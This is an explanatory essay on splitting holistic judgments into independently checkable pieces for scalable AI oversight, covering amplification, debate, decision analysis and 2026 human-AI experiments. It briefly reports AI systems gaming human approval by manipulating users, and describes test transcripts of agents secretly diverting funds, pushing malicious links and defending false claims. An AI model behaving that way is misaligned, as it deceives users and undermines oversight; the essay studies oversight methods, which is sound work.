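# Limits of factoring holistic judgment into independently checkable pieces

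## What splitting a judgment is meant to achieve

In factored cognition, many people, or many copies of an AI system, each do a small, mostly independent part of a difficult thinking task without needing to see the whole. It can be used to check judgments that are too large for one person to check. Someone splits the judgment into smaller claims, a different person checks each claim, and a last step combines the answers into a verdict. AI safety researchers took up the idea around 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily assess. Committees and companies have divided up hard questions for much longer, and many of the method's difficulties would exist without AI.

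### Approval without checking

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the system to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The system therefore learns to earn approval, which is close enough to learning to do good work as long as people can tell good work from bad. When they can't, they approve of work that looks good, and further training makes the work look better without necessarily improving it.

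Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe some tasks as "beyond human scale". Their examples include making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task, and cannot take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt either. The obvious substitutes for judgment are poor. One is to wait and see how things turn out, but economic growth takes years to show whether a policy was any good, and a system that gets one lesson every few years learns very slowly. Another is to reward something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that pushes hard on that number may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. (This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good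 measure.)

The shortage of judgment already affects AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), so a growing amount of finished work waits for their judgment.

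Some errors in such work are easy to point to once someone has found them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A bad choice of research direction contains no specific error of this kind to point to.

### Holistic judgments

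A holistic judgment is reached by weighing many considerations together, where the weight of one can depend on the others. When a funder chooses between research proposals, for example, a bold idea counts for a lot if the applicants have the skill to carry it out and for almost nothing if they don't. Neither the idea nor the skill counts for much if another laboratory is about to publish the same result.

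An analyst might have to judge whether a neighbouring state is preparing an attack. Troops are near the border, the army has cancelled leave, and a minister has given an angry speech. Each has an ordinary explanation. How worrying they are depends on whether they happened at the same time and on what that state's army normally does every autumn.

Weighing trade-offs between design goals is also a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria of success, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system that differ in usefulness, cost and risk. Choosing between them requires deciding how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years, and how much an unreliable line matters for people who have no other way to get to work.

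People split a judgment in the hope that someone who cannot judge the transit plan as a whole can still judge whether one passenger forecast is sound. The textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* argues that simpler tasks are easier to verify, so people can give a better training signal on them. That is surely true of the parts, but it doesn't follow that good verdicts on the parts yield a good verdict on the plan. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

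### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, built a research project around the question of how far splitting can go. *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. The hypothesis is that people can solve difficult problems by recursively splitting them into self-contained tasks, each of which one person can do in about ten minutes. Anyone who receives a task that is still too large may split it again and pass the parts on. The ten minutes cover reading the question, deciding what to ask others, reading their answers and writing a reply.

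Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question in a field of physics you have never heard of. Alone, you would probably fail because you could not learn enough in time. But you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, the two layers give you 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a year of full-time work. Nobody in the arrangement has thought about anything for longer than fifteen minutes, and the hypothesis is that this doesn't matter much.

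Most of the difficulty comes from requiring each task to be "self-contained". A person must be able to answer correctly using only the information that comes with the task. They cannot count on knowing the larger question, on knowing what other people are finding out at the same time, or on having a skill that takes weeks to acquire. The written briefing must therefore include everything relevant and still be short enough to leave time for thinking. Whoever asked the question receives a written answer, but little of the understanding that the other person built up while finding it. Since splitting is itself part of the work, picking good subquestions has to be a ten-minute task too. Ought writes "mostly" independent, which allows for some dependence between tasks, and it later tested the idea in experiments with arguments about film reviews.

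### Three proposals from 2018

In *iterated amplification*, a method that Christiano and colleagues propose, a person splits a question into subquestions, several copies of the AI system in training answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to imitate these combined answers, which makes the copies more capable in the next round. The training signal comes entirely from how the person splits questions and combines answers, with no outside measure of a good answer. In experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, the system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

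*Debate* sets two AI systems against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One of their mathematical examples shows how the splitting works. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false. Bob says which half, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number. If both sides play well, the judge can decide the debate from one path through the tree of possible arguments, without examining the rest.

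*Recursive reward modelling* applies the reward-model method in stages. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggest training simple AI assistants first and then using them to help people evaluate a more capable system. If that system writes fantasy novels, for example, reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and a person judges the novel using their reports. The assistants are trained in the same way, on people's approval of each report. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes grow from one stage to the next or the training can dampen them.

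Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all reduce a task to simpler parts that people can supervise. The three proposals differ in who answers the subquestions: independent copies of the model in amplification, a party with a stake in the outcome in debate, and assistants that people have trained for evaluation in recursive reward modelling.

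Wu and colleagues tried the idea on whole novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages, a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised the passages, and the same model then summarised the summaries until one was left. People could judge each step without having read the book. Each judgment from someone who had read it would have cost over fifty times as much. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human ones. Many left out important details or missed the broader context, as expected when each step uses only a fragment of the text, though a weak model could also cause this. Wu and colleagues leave open how many natural tasks people can split in this way.

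### Producing an answer and checking one

Ought frames the hypothesis mainly as a way of producing answers. Splitting can also be used to check a finished answer or argument, which is known as factored evaluation and is often easier. Someone answering a hard question does not know at the start which subquestions will matter, and tends to find out by answering a few useless ones. When the answer already exists, whoever produced it can list the claims it rests on, and the checkers can start from those.

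Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Their example, from the theory of computation, is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. This can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions if the user receives only the answer, because checking it means redoing the work. Leike and colleagues reply that also asking for an explanation restores the advantage, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than finding one. This seems right for a proof but is less clear for a funding decision, where a reader can agree with every sentence of the explanation and still doubt the choice.

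A split used to decide which work earns approval has to be exhaustive. Leike and colleagues warn that if the people evaluating a novel forget to assess one aspect of it, the system may take that aspect in any direction. They suggest that one AI system propose the split and another look for omissions. Amplification can work with an inefficient split and an incomplete list of subquestions, because Christiano and colleagues require only that the answers help. A team that does 10% better than a single copy still gives that copy something to learn from.

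### Three conditions for a correct verdict

An argument that someone has laid out for checking often takes the form of a claim tree, with a main claim at the top, the subclaims that support it underneath, and the evidence for each subclaim at the bottom. Suppose a city has to choose between a tram and a bus line, and a planner argues for the tram:

- Main claim: the city should build the tram.
  - The tram will carry more passengers at rush hour. (Evidence: a passenger forecast.)
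  - The city can afford to build and run the tram. (Evidence: the costs of comparable projects.)
  - The tram will serve the districts where few people own cars at least as well as the buses would. (Evidence: a route map and census figures.)

Suppose also that the tram is the right choice exactly when all three subclaims are true. Real choices are more complicated, but this simple case shows where splitting a judgment can go wrong.

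A split check is certain to give the right verdict if it meets three conditions. First, the pieces must together settle the question, meaning that there is some rule *f* such that *V* = *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) in every situation that could arise, where *V* is the right verdict and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are the true answers to the pieces. Second, each checker must judge their piece correctly from the briefing, so that the checkers return *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Third, the recombination, the step that turns the answers into a verdict, must be sound, meaning that the rule people apply to those answers agrees with *f*. *Task Decomposition* lists similar conditions, namely that people can split the task recursively, complete the parts independently and combine the results. Independence helps with the briefing and composability with the recombination, but neither guarantees that someone has thought of every piece.

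Suppose the planner leaves out the subclaim about car ownership, and the tram in fact bypasses the districts that need it most. Two checkers correctly confirm that the tram will carry more passengers and that the city can afford it, but the overall verdict is still wrong. No rule for combining their answers could have fixed this, because the checkers would have given the same two answers if the tram did reach those districts.

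With the full tree, the trouble can lie in a briefing. The person checking the cost receives figures from comparable projects, all of them on flat ground, while the survey showing that this line needs a tunnel goes to somebody else. They reason well and answer that the city can afford the tram, and it can't. Asking them to be more careful would not help, since nothing in front of them is wrong. (The failure can also be deliberate, as when an argument contains so many plausible steps that nobody can find the false one.)

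Combining the answers can produce the wrong judgment even when every answer is correct. Suppose the checkers find that the tram will carry more passengers and serve the right districts, but that the city cannot afford it. The last finding is enough to reject the tram, but if the council counts the three answers as votes, it will approve the tram two to one.

Faults can also cancel out. If the passenger checker had misread the forecast and answered no, the same vote would have gone against the tram, and the council would have reached the right decision through two mistakes.

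## Testing whether a judgment can be split

A judgment is separable if people can judge each part correctly without knowing the answers to the other parts. One way to test this in advance is to imagine that the answer to one part changes and see whether the answer to another part changes too. Suppose a city's planned tram attracts twice as many passengers as expected. The city then needs longer platforms and more vehicles, which changes the right answer to the cost question, so whoever checks the cost has to know the passenger forecast.

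Sometimes the answer to one question affects only how much another answer matters. The boldness of a research proposal matters more when the applicants are skilled, but a checker can rate boldness without knowing anything about the applicants. This kind of dependence is easier to handle because whoever combines the ratings can adjust for it if they know about it.

### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) worked out when a complicated system can be split into almost independent pieces. He illustrates the idea with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the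 rooms still differ from one another. After a few days the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. The rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when every rate between different rooms is below some small number ε. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building.

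Someone splitting a judgment should give questions that keep affecting each other to the same checker. That checker may need a summary figure from the others, such as the total budget, but not the details behind it. Whether questions can be separated also depends on the time span. A planner can probably forecast next year's tram passengers without asking about housing, but over thirty years people move to be near the line, so the passenger and housing forecasts depend on each other.

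Independence can save an enormous amount of work. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the burglar can leave a dial alone once it has clicked. Checkers who work separately need a similar sign that a piece is right whatever the other pieces turn out to be.

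Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, but he argues that they are common in nature, and that systems in which almost everything affects almost everything else about equally are much rarer. Consumption is an awkward exception among his own examples, because it has strong links to most other parts of an economy. *Simon on complexity* (2013) describes his picture of society as significantly incomplete because he never took in the later theory of complex adaptive systems, whose members keep adjusting to one another.

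Simon was also writing about systems, and in a judgment, what the judge wants can link parts that don't interact in the system itself. For example, two laboratories may have no contact, but a funder may still value the second less after paying for the first because both are working on the same vaccine.

### When a value is a weighted sum

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with several good and bad features, has a test for links of this kind. Its standard model is the additive value function, which Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write as

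*v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *λ*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *λ*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *λ*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Suppose a doctor is comparing job offers by three features (*n* = 3), where *x*₁ is the salary, *x*₂ the location and *x*₃ the prestige. The function *v*₁ turns the salary into a score, from 0 for the worst salary under consideration to 1 for the best, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ do the same for location and prestige. The weight *λ*ᵢ reflects how much it matters to go from the worst to the best level of feature *i*. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The value of the whole offer is *v*.

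The doctor's preferences fit this formula only if they satisfy *mutual preferential independence*, which means that her preferences within any group of features don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. If she would give up $20,000 of salary to work in Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor when both hospitals are famous, she must be willing to give up the same amount when both are obscure. With three or more features, some additive function ranks the offers correctly if and only if this condition holds. Smith and Dyer trace this result to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, among other sources.

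With two features, a different condition applies instead, and it can fail in ordinary cases. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer who would enjoy extra space in a cheap house, because there would be money left over for parties. In an expensive house the same space would only mean more cleaning, so no fixed number of points for an extra room can represent this buyer's preferences.

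Even when a judgment passes the test, checkers who look at one feature at a time may not find the suitable scores that the theorem guarantees exist. Smith and Dyer give the example of someone who values a future life, at a given level of consumption, at its quality (between 0.2 and 1) times the square root of its length in years. These preferences satisfy the condition because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but the scores that make the sum work put the halfway point at about 0.45.

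Adding separate scores for quality and length of life can reverse a person's own ranking. Suppose one checker scores quality and another scores length in the natural way, with 50 years as the longest life considered, and both scores get equal weight. Two years in perfect health score 1 for quality and 0.2 for length, for a total of 1.2. Eighteen years at a quality of 0.6 score 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 1.1. The sum favours the two years, but the person values them at 1.4 and the eighteen years at 2.5.

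The sum goes wrong because better health is worth more to someone with more years to enjoy it. Scoring features separately requires what Smith and Dyer call *difference independence*, which means that an improvement in one feature is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Practitioners often assume this without mentioning it. In one study for the US Air Force, analysts scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes, which form 8,911 pairs that could interact, and described their method only as standard decision analysis. Putting a price on each feature doesn't avoid the assumption. If the doctor would pay more to live in San Francisco when her salary is higher, nobody can price the city without knowing her salary.

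When adding the parts of a judgment gives the wrong result, the judgment may still be separable under another rule. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying the length of a life by its quality because, as Morton points out, an extension of zero years is worth nothing however good the health would be. One expert can estimate the years and another the quality, and multiplying their estimates gives the right result.

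Smith and Dyer recommend checking two conditions before adding up scores. The trade-off between two features should not depend on the levels of the others, and the value of improving one feature should not depend on the others either. Simple sums often beat experts' overall judgments even when these conditions hold only roughly, but badly chosen weights or scales can spoil a sum even when both conditions hold.

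### Four projects and two grants

Suppose a funder can afford two of four medical projects that cost the same. Projects A and B are trials of similar vaccines, worth 5 and 4 on their own. Project C collects blood samples and project D develops a test for analysing them, and each is worth 1 alone. The two trials would provide much of the same information, so together they are worth only 6. The samples and the test are much more useful together, so as a pair they are worth 12. Every other pair is worth the sum of its two projects' separate values.

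| Pair | Sum of the separate values | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 |
| A and D | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |
| B and D | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 2 | 12 |

Four checkers each assess one project and get its value exactly right. The funder adds up their answers, expects 9 from A and B, and gets 6. The four values aren't enough to determine which projects to choose, because the same values would be correct if the projects didn't affect each other's value, and then A and B would be the best choice.

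Choosing one project at a time, while accounting for those already chosen, doesn't help either. The funder starts with A, and each of the others would then add 1, so the total is again 6. The funder has no reason to prefer either C or D until the other has been chosen.

Asking about pairs would fix this example with two extra pieces: A and B are worth 3 less together than apart, and C and D are worth 10 more. But the funder doesn't know beforehand which pairs matter, so somebody has to check all six. Twenty projects have 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 subsets in all. At Ought's ten minutes per task, the pairs would take about 32 hours and the groups of three another 190 hours. Checking every subset would take one person about 87 working years.

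### Philosophical arguments against splitting

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. In his view, a beautiful thing that nobody sees has little value, and so does mere awareness, but someone's awareness of a beautiful thing has great value. Moore also held that a part keeps its own value when it enters a whole. On this view, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts plus an amount, positive or negative, that belongs to the combination.

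That extra amount plays the same role as the 10 points for the samples and the test. Organic unities show that scoring the parts alone can give a badly wrong result, and that somebody has to look at the combinations too, which takes extra work. They would make splitting pointless only if the extra amounts were so numerous and irregular that working them out took as much effort as judging the whole from scratch.

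Jonathan Dancy's *holism of reasons* goes further, because it denies that a consideration has a fixed force. A consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it stops being one if you learn that they stole the book from a library. A checker who knows only that you borrowed the book can't tell how much that fact matters.

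W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher, took a position in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as accepting general principles about single duties, such as keeping promises, but not about what someone ought to do all things considered. If Ross was right, people can check the pieces separately but need judgment to combine them. Moral particularists such as Dancy doubt even the principles about single duties. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, describes particularism as the view that searching for multiple basic principles is futile, whether one hopes to find a few or hundreds.

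If particularism is true, nobody can write a complete checklist for moral decisions in advance, however much time they have. People can still split up a single case. Someone who knows the whole story can ask another person to find out whether the lender owned the book, and then decide what the answer means. But choosing that question and using its answer both require knowing the whole story, so the holistic judgment has only moved to a different person.

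Particularism can also be disputed. Its opponents can write the exception into the reason ("you borrowed the book from its owner"), and it is hard to see how an animal's suffering could ever fail to count against an action. A particularist will answer that the list of exceptions is endless. That may be true of ethics as a whole, but a short list could be enough for a funding programme that asks the same dozen questions about every proposal.

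Jerry Fodor made a related argument about belief in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that deciding what to believe is *isotropic*, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. A finding in botany could matter to astronomy if someone saw the connection. He also called it *Quinean*, after W. V. Quine, because the support for a belief depends partly on features of the entire system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Fodor concluded that specialised mental units with access only to their own kind of information could not decide what to believe. A checker with a short briefing has much the same limitation.

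Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, replies that people revise their beliefs despite limited time and memory, so some workable shortcut must exist. Stephens proposes that specialised units and rules of thumb come close enough to considering everything. But these shortcuts cause systematic errors, which leave people with some beliefs they cannot revise and some contradictions they cannot remove.

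Isotropy leaves splitting possible, because any fact may turn out to be relevant to a judgment but most won't be. However, nobody can guarantee in advance that a briefing contains everything relevant. Someone who judges the whole alone has no such guarantee either, since nobody can go through all their beliefs, but they may happen to remember something relevant they read years ago. A checker who has ten minutes and has never heard of the larger question is less likely to do so. Simplicity raises a separate difficulty because it is a property of the whole theory, so judging it requires looking at the whole theory or a good summary of it.

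### How many interactions matter

In practice, though, strong interactions are often few and can become pieces themselves. Sometimes merging two pieces is enough. Morton advises analysts to define options so that they can evaluate each without knowing whether the others will go ahead. Because he doesn't like black coffee, he can't evaluate coffee without knowing whether he will also get milk, so he makes coffee with milk a single option. Likewise, the blood samples and the test could be submitted for funding as one project worth 12.

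Another method is to keep the pieces separate and add their interaction as an extra item. *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis* (Liesiö, Kee and Malo, 2024) gives the example of an agency restoring a recreational area. Three of its ten possible projects are close together, and carrying out all three would make the area more attractive than their separate scores suggest. The agency estimates the size of this bonus and counts it only if it chooses all three. The bonus is harder to estimate than an ordinary score, and whoever estimates it has to know about three projects instead of one.

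Liesiö and colleagues also simulated what happens when a funder leaves interactions out. Each simulated funder chose from 30 projects with 30 interactions among them, and had enough money to cover half the projects' total cost. When the interactions were strong, funders who ignored them all got only about half of the best achievable value on average and made nearly 40% of their funding decisions wrongly. The losses were much smaller when the interactions were weak. In simulations with only pairwise interactions, including the largest 20% recovered most of the value. However, the simulated funders knew which interactions were the largest, and finding that out takes most of the effort.

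Interactions can be common. Liesiö and colleagues re-examined a real choice between ten research and development projects, in which 32 of the 45 pairs had synergies. But the largest synergy added only about 0.02, while single projects were worth between 0.40 and 0.65. Including only the 14 largest synergies led to the same choice as including all 32, even when Liesiö and colleagues multiplied every synergy by ten. When they multiplied the synergies by a hundred, ignoring them lost more than half of the value, and including just the seven largest recovered nearly all of it.

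Durbach, Algorta and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions*, tested shortcuts that avoid asking about every combination of projects, since 50 projects have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. One shortcut needs as little as one question per project, which is whether it gains from being combined with any other. The funder considers the projects that gain before the rest. In simulations with a budget of 30% of the total cost, this secured about 80% of the available gain. A more laborious method, which repeatedly adds the project that brings the most extra value for its cost, secured 85%.

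With the four medical projects, the order is reversed. The shortcut selects the samples and the test, while the more laborious method starts with the first vaccine trial and ends up with 6. Durbach and colleagues caution that people may not be able to reliably answer the question the shortcut depends on. Someone checking the blood test could hardly answer it without knowing about the samples.

People who look at everything themselves also miss interactions. Durbach and colleagues asked students to choose a few projects using a computer that showed how each change would affect the total. A best combination was found by 51 of 73 students when the projects didn't interact, compared with 16 of 74 when they did. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the task without interactions had three equally good answers and the task with them had only one. Students who solved the task with interactions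 had added or removed projects about 18 times, compared with an average of 8, so trying more combinations probably helped.

How much effort to spend on finding interactions depends on the case. *When to Consider Synergies In Project Portfolio Decisions* (Keisler, 2005) compares simulated strategies for funding projects, ranging from judging every project in isolation to finding every synergy. Minimal, moderate and major efforts to find synergies were each worthwhile in some conditions.

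### Questions to ask before splitting

Before splitting a decision about research funding, a funder should ask the experts on each proposal which other proposals would make it redundant and which would make it much more valuable. This should include the weak proposals, because the blood samples and the test would never reach a shortlist based on separate scores. The experts need at least a one-line description of every other proposal to answer.

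The main test for splitting a strategic judgment is whether one report would mean something different if another turned out to be false. If the troops near the border and the cancelled leave are worrying only in combination, a checker with all the dates should assess their timing as a separate piece. If the other side might react, for example if reinforcing the border could provoke the attack, the same person should judge both what the neighbour intends and how to respond.

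Testing whether a design can be split involves looking for anything that many parts draw on, such as weight, power or money. This links the parts as consumption links the industries in Simon's account of the economy. The designers can often loosen the link by giving each part a fixed allowance, so that one team can work on the vehicles and another on the stations without constant consultation. But if every other part has to change when one exceeds its allowance, the allowances have only hidden the dependence.

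A short trial can settle doubtful cases. Someone writes a good and a bad answer to one piece, and a checker judges a second piece twice, assuming a different answer each time. If the verdicts match, different people can probably check the two pieces. If they differ, the checker's briefing needs to include the answer to the first piece, or the two pieces should be combined. If the verdicts differ for most of the pairs tested, it is probably better to have the whole judged by one person, or by a few people who can talk to each other.

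## Choosing the pieces

Even if a judgment passes these tests, someone still has to choose the pieces. A funding programme that asks the same questions about every proposal can work hard on its list once and reuse it for years. A one-off decision needs a new list, often written in a hurry.

The tram planner knows the argument best but also wants the tram, and can leave out the claims most likely to defeat the proposal. The council members have no such motive, but they may know too little about trams to realise that someone should ask about tunnels. An AI model can write a split in seconds and can easily produce a hundred of them. In 2026, two research teams tested what happens when a model chooses the pieces and people help to answer them. Earlier research examined whether people notice when a piece is missing.

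### Missing branches

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system can fail. The failure is at the top, general causes branch off below it, and each of those branches into more specific causes, so a fault tree has the same shape as a claim tree. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used the example of a car that won't start. Their full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and one for all other problems. They asked people to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and to estimate how many belonged under each branch.

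People who saw the full tree put an average of 7.8 cases under "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so going by the first group's estimates, the second group should have put 46.8 cases there. They put 14.0, which included only about 6 of the 39 cases from the missing branches. They spread the rest over the branches they could still see, and so attributed more cases to the battery and the fuel system than the first group did. Professional mechanics did much the same.

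Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree, either everywhere or only to some branches, made little difference to people's estimates. But people thought a branch was more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Replacing "Can the city afford the tram?" with one question about the track and another about the vehicles may therefore lead the council to give cost more weight, even though the cost hasn't changed. If the council counts each answer as a vote, cost also gets two votes instead of one. One precaution is to decide how much weight cost should have before splitting it, and then divide that weight between the two questions.

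Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't notice that causes are missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything that matters. People mainly failed to think of the missing causes, and uncertainty about the categories sometimes made the problem worse.

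If that is right, warning checkers that a list may be incomplete won't help much, because they can't weigh something they haven't thought of. Asking someone who hasn't seen the list to write their own, and then comparing the two, would probably work better. Leike and colleagues similarly suggest having a second AI system look for omissions, but if that system starts from the first one's list, it may miss the same things.

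Another check is to suppose that every answer is favourable and ask how the verdict could still be wrong. In the tram's case, this would mean that it carries more passengers and the city can afford it, yet a year after it opens everybody calls it a mistake. Someone who knows the city, if asked why, has a fair chance of replying that the tram doesn't go where people need it, which is the piece the planner left out.

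### When a model makes the split

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose the pieces. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8 and could also correct the other answers. The model then combined everything into a final answer. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and sent fewer than two to people.

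People's time is expensive, so it makes sense to use it on the parts the model is unsure about. Xu and colleagues tried this on questions where the model had little confidence in its answer to the whole question, since help should matter most there. The counts below are correct answers on the 122 questions they kept for testing. In the two columns that involve people, each answer is the majority answer from about three people.

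| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

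Splitting did worse overall than either people or the model alone. Xu and colleagues report that it beat unaided people by 10 percentage points on fact search, 25 on reading and 18 on the very hard questions, but these gains amount to two, four and two questions. With samples this small, the explanations they found by reading the individual splits are more informative than the percentages.

Fact search is well suited to splitting. To find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, one person can look up the year and another the election, and the first only has to give the second the year. The model sent almost half of these subtasks to people, who could search the web, which suggests that it could identify where it needed help.

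The gain on reading is weak evidence about dividing work between people and a model, because the model sent people only about one subtask in 200. The final score was the same as the model's own, which is roughly what we would expect when the model answers nearly everything itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that the split helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages, which may be true.

On the science questions the split turned six correct answers into one. The one success was a problem in organic chemistry whose reagents act one after another, so each step made a natural subtask. The others required people to satisfy several constraints at once, for instance to find a molecule that fits both its measured spectrum and its symmetry. On some of them the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, asked nobody for help, and was still wrong. (The right answer was always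 the first option in the list, which may have flattered the people who worked alone.)

For some of the reasoning puzzles, the model's subtasks left out the hardest step. In a typical logic puzzle, several people make statements about who is lying, and the solver has to find the only way of assigning liars and truth-tellers that fits all the statements. The model translated each statement into formal logic, correctly and with full confidence, but left finding that assignment to the final recombination, where no person could help.

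### Fourteen subtasks about a spreadsheet

In the deception questions, people read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The paper's introduction gives the effect of splitting on these questions as zero percentage points, but the detailed results are much worse. With splitting, all 17 answers were wrong, whereas unaided people got 9 right and the model got 14.

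In one transcript, an agent secretly moved funds to an unauthorised account. The model divided the task of judging this transcript into 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, but none was about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. It answered all 14 itself with high confidence and sent none to a person.

In another transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and how to keep cats away. In a third, an assistant defended a false claim. The model at least checked the claim, but the questions it gave people covered sources and alternative motives, and none directly addressed whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

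In each case the model had split up the subject matter of the transcript instead of the question it was supposed to answer. About a third of the transcripts in these collections showed honest assistants, so even always answering "not suspicious" should normally have got a few right. A score of zero out of 17 suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question at all.

Routing by confidence could not have caught the missing piece, because a missing piece has no confidence score. The threshold of 0.8 protects only against wrong answers to the pieces that were included. The model was confident because those subtasks were easy, and it may well have answered all 14 correctly. The tram plan failed in the same way when it left out the subclaim about car ownership, but here the missing piece was the main purpose of the exercise.

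A person could have spotted the problem in a minute by showing someone the 14 subtasks and asking them to guess the original question. Nobody would guess that it was about theft. Keeping the original question as one of the pieces, with the full transcript attached, would also have helped, since unaided people got about half of these transcripts right.

Xu and colleagues propose telling the model what kind of question it has, so that for a transcript it checks whether each part of the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They also suggest using at most five or six subtasks per question, because people lose track of how the pieces connect. Finally, they suggest requiring the model to include the step that decides the answer. The transcripts about agents had the most subtasks, more than 13 on average, so a long list can still be incomplete.

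### More correct answers, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised procedure on a much larger scale, with 3,957 questions and 416 people. The model, this time Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall objective before splitting a question and explain why each subtask was relevant. It answered each subtask several times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often the answers agreed. People saw the confident answers already filled in, could edit them, and answered the remaining subtasks themselves. The model could then split unresolved parts again or write a final answer for the person to review.

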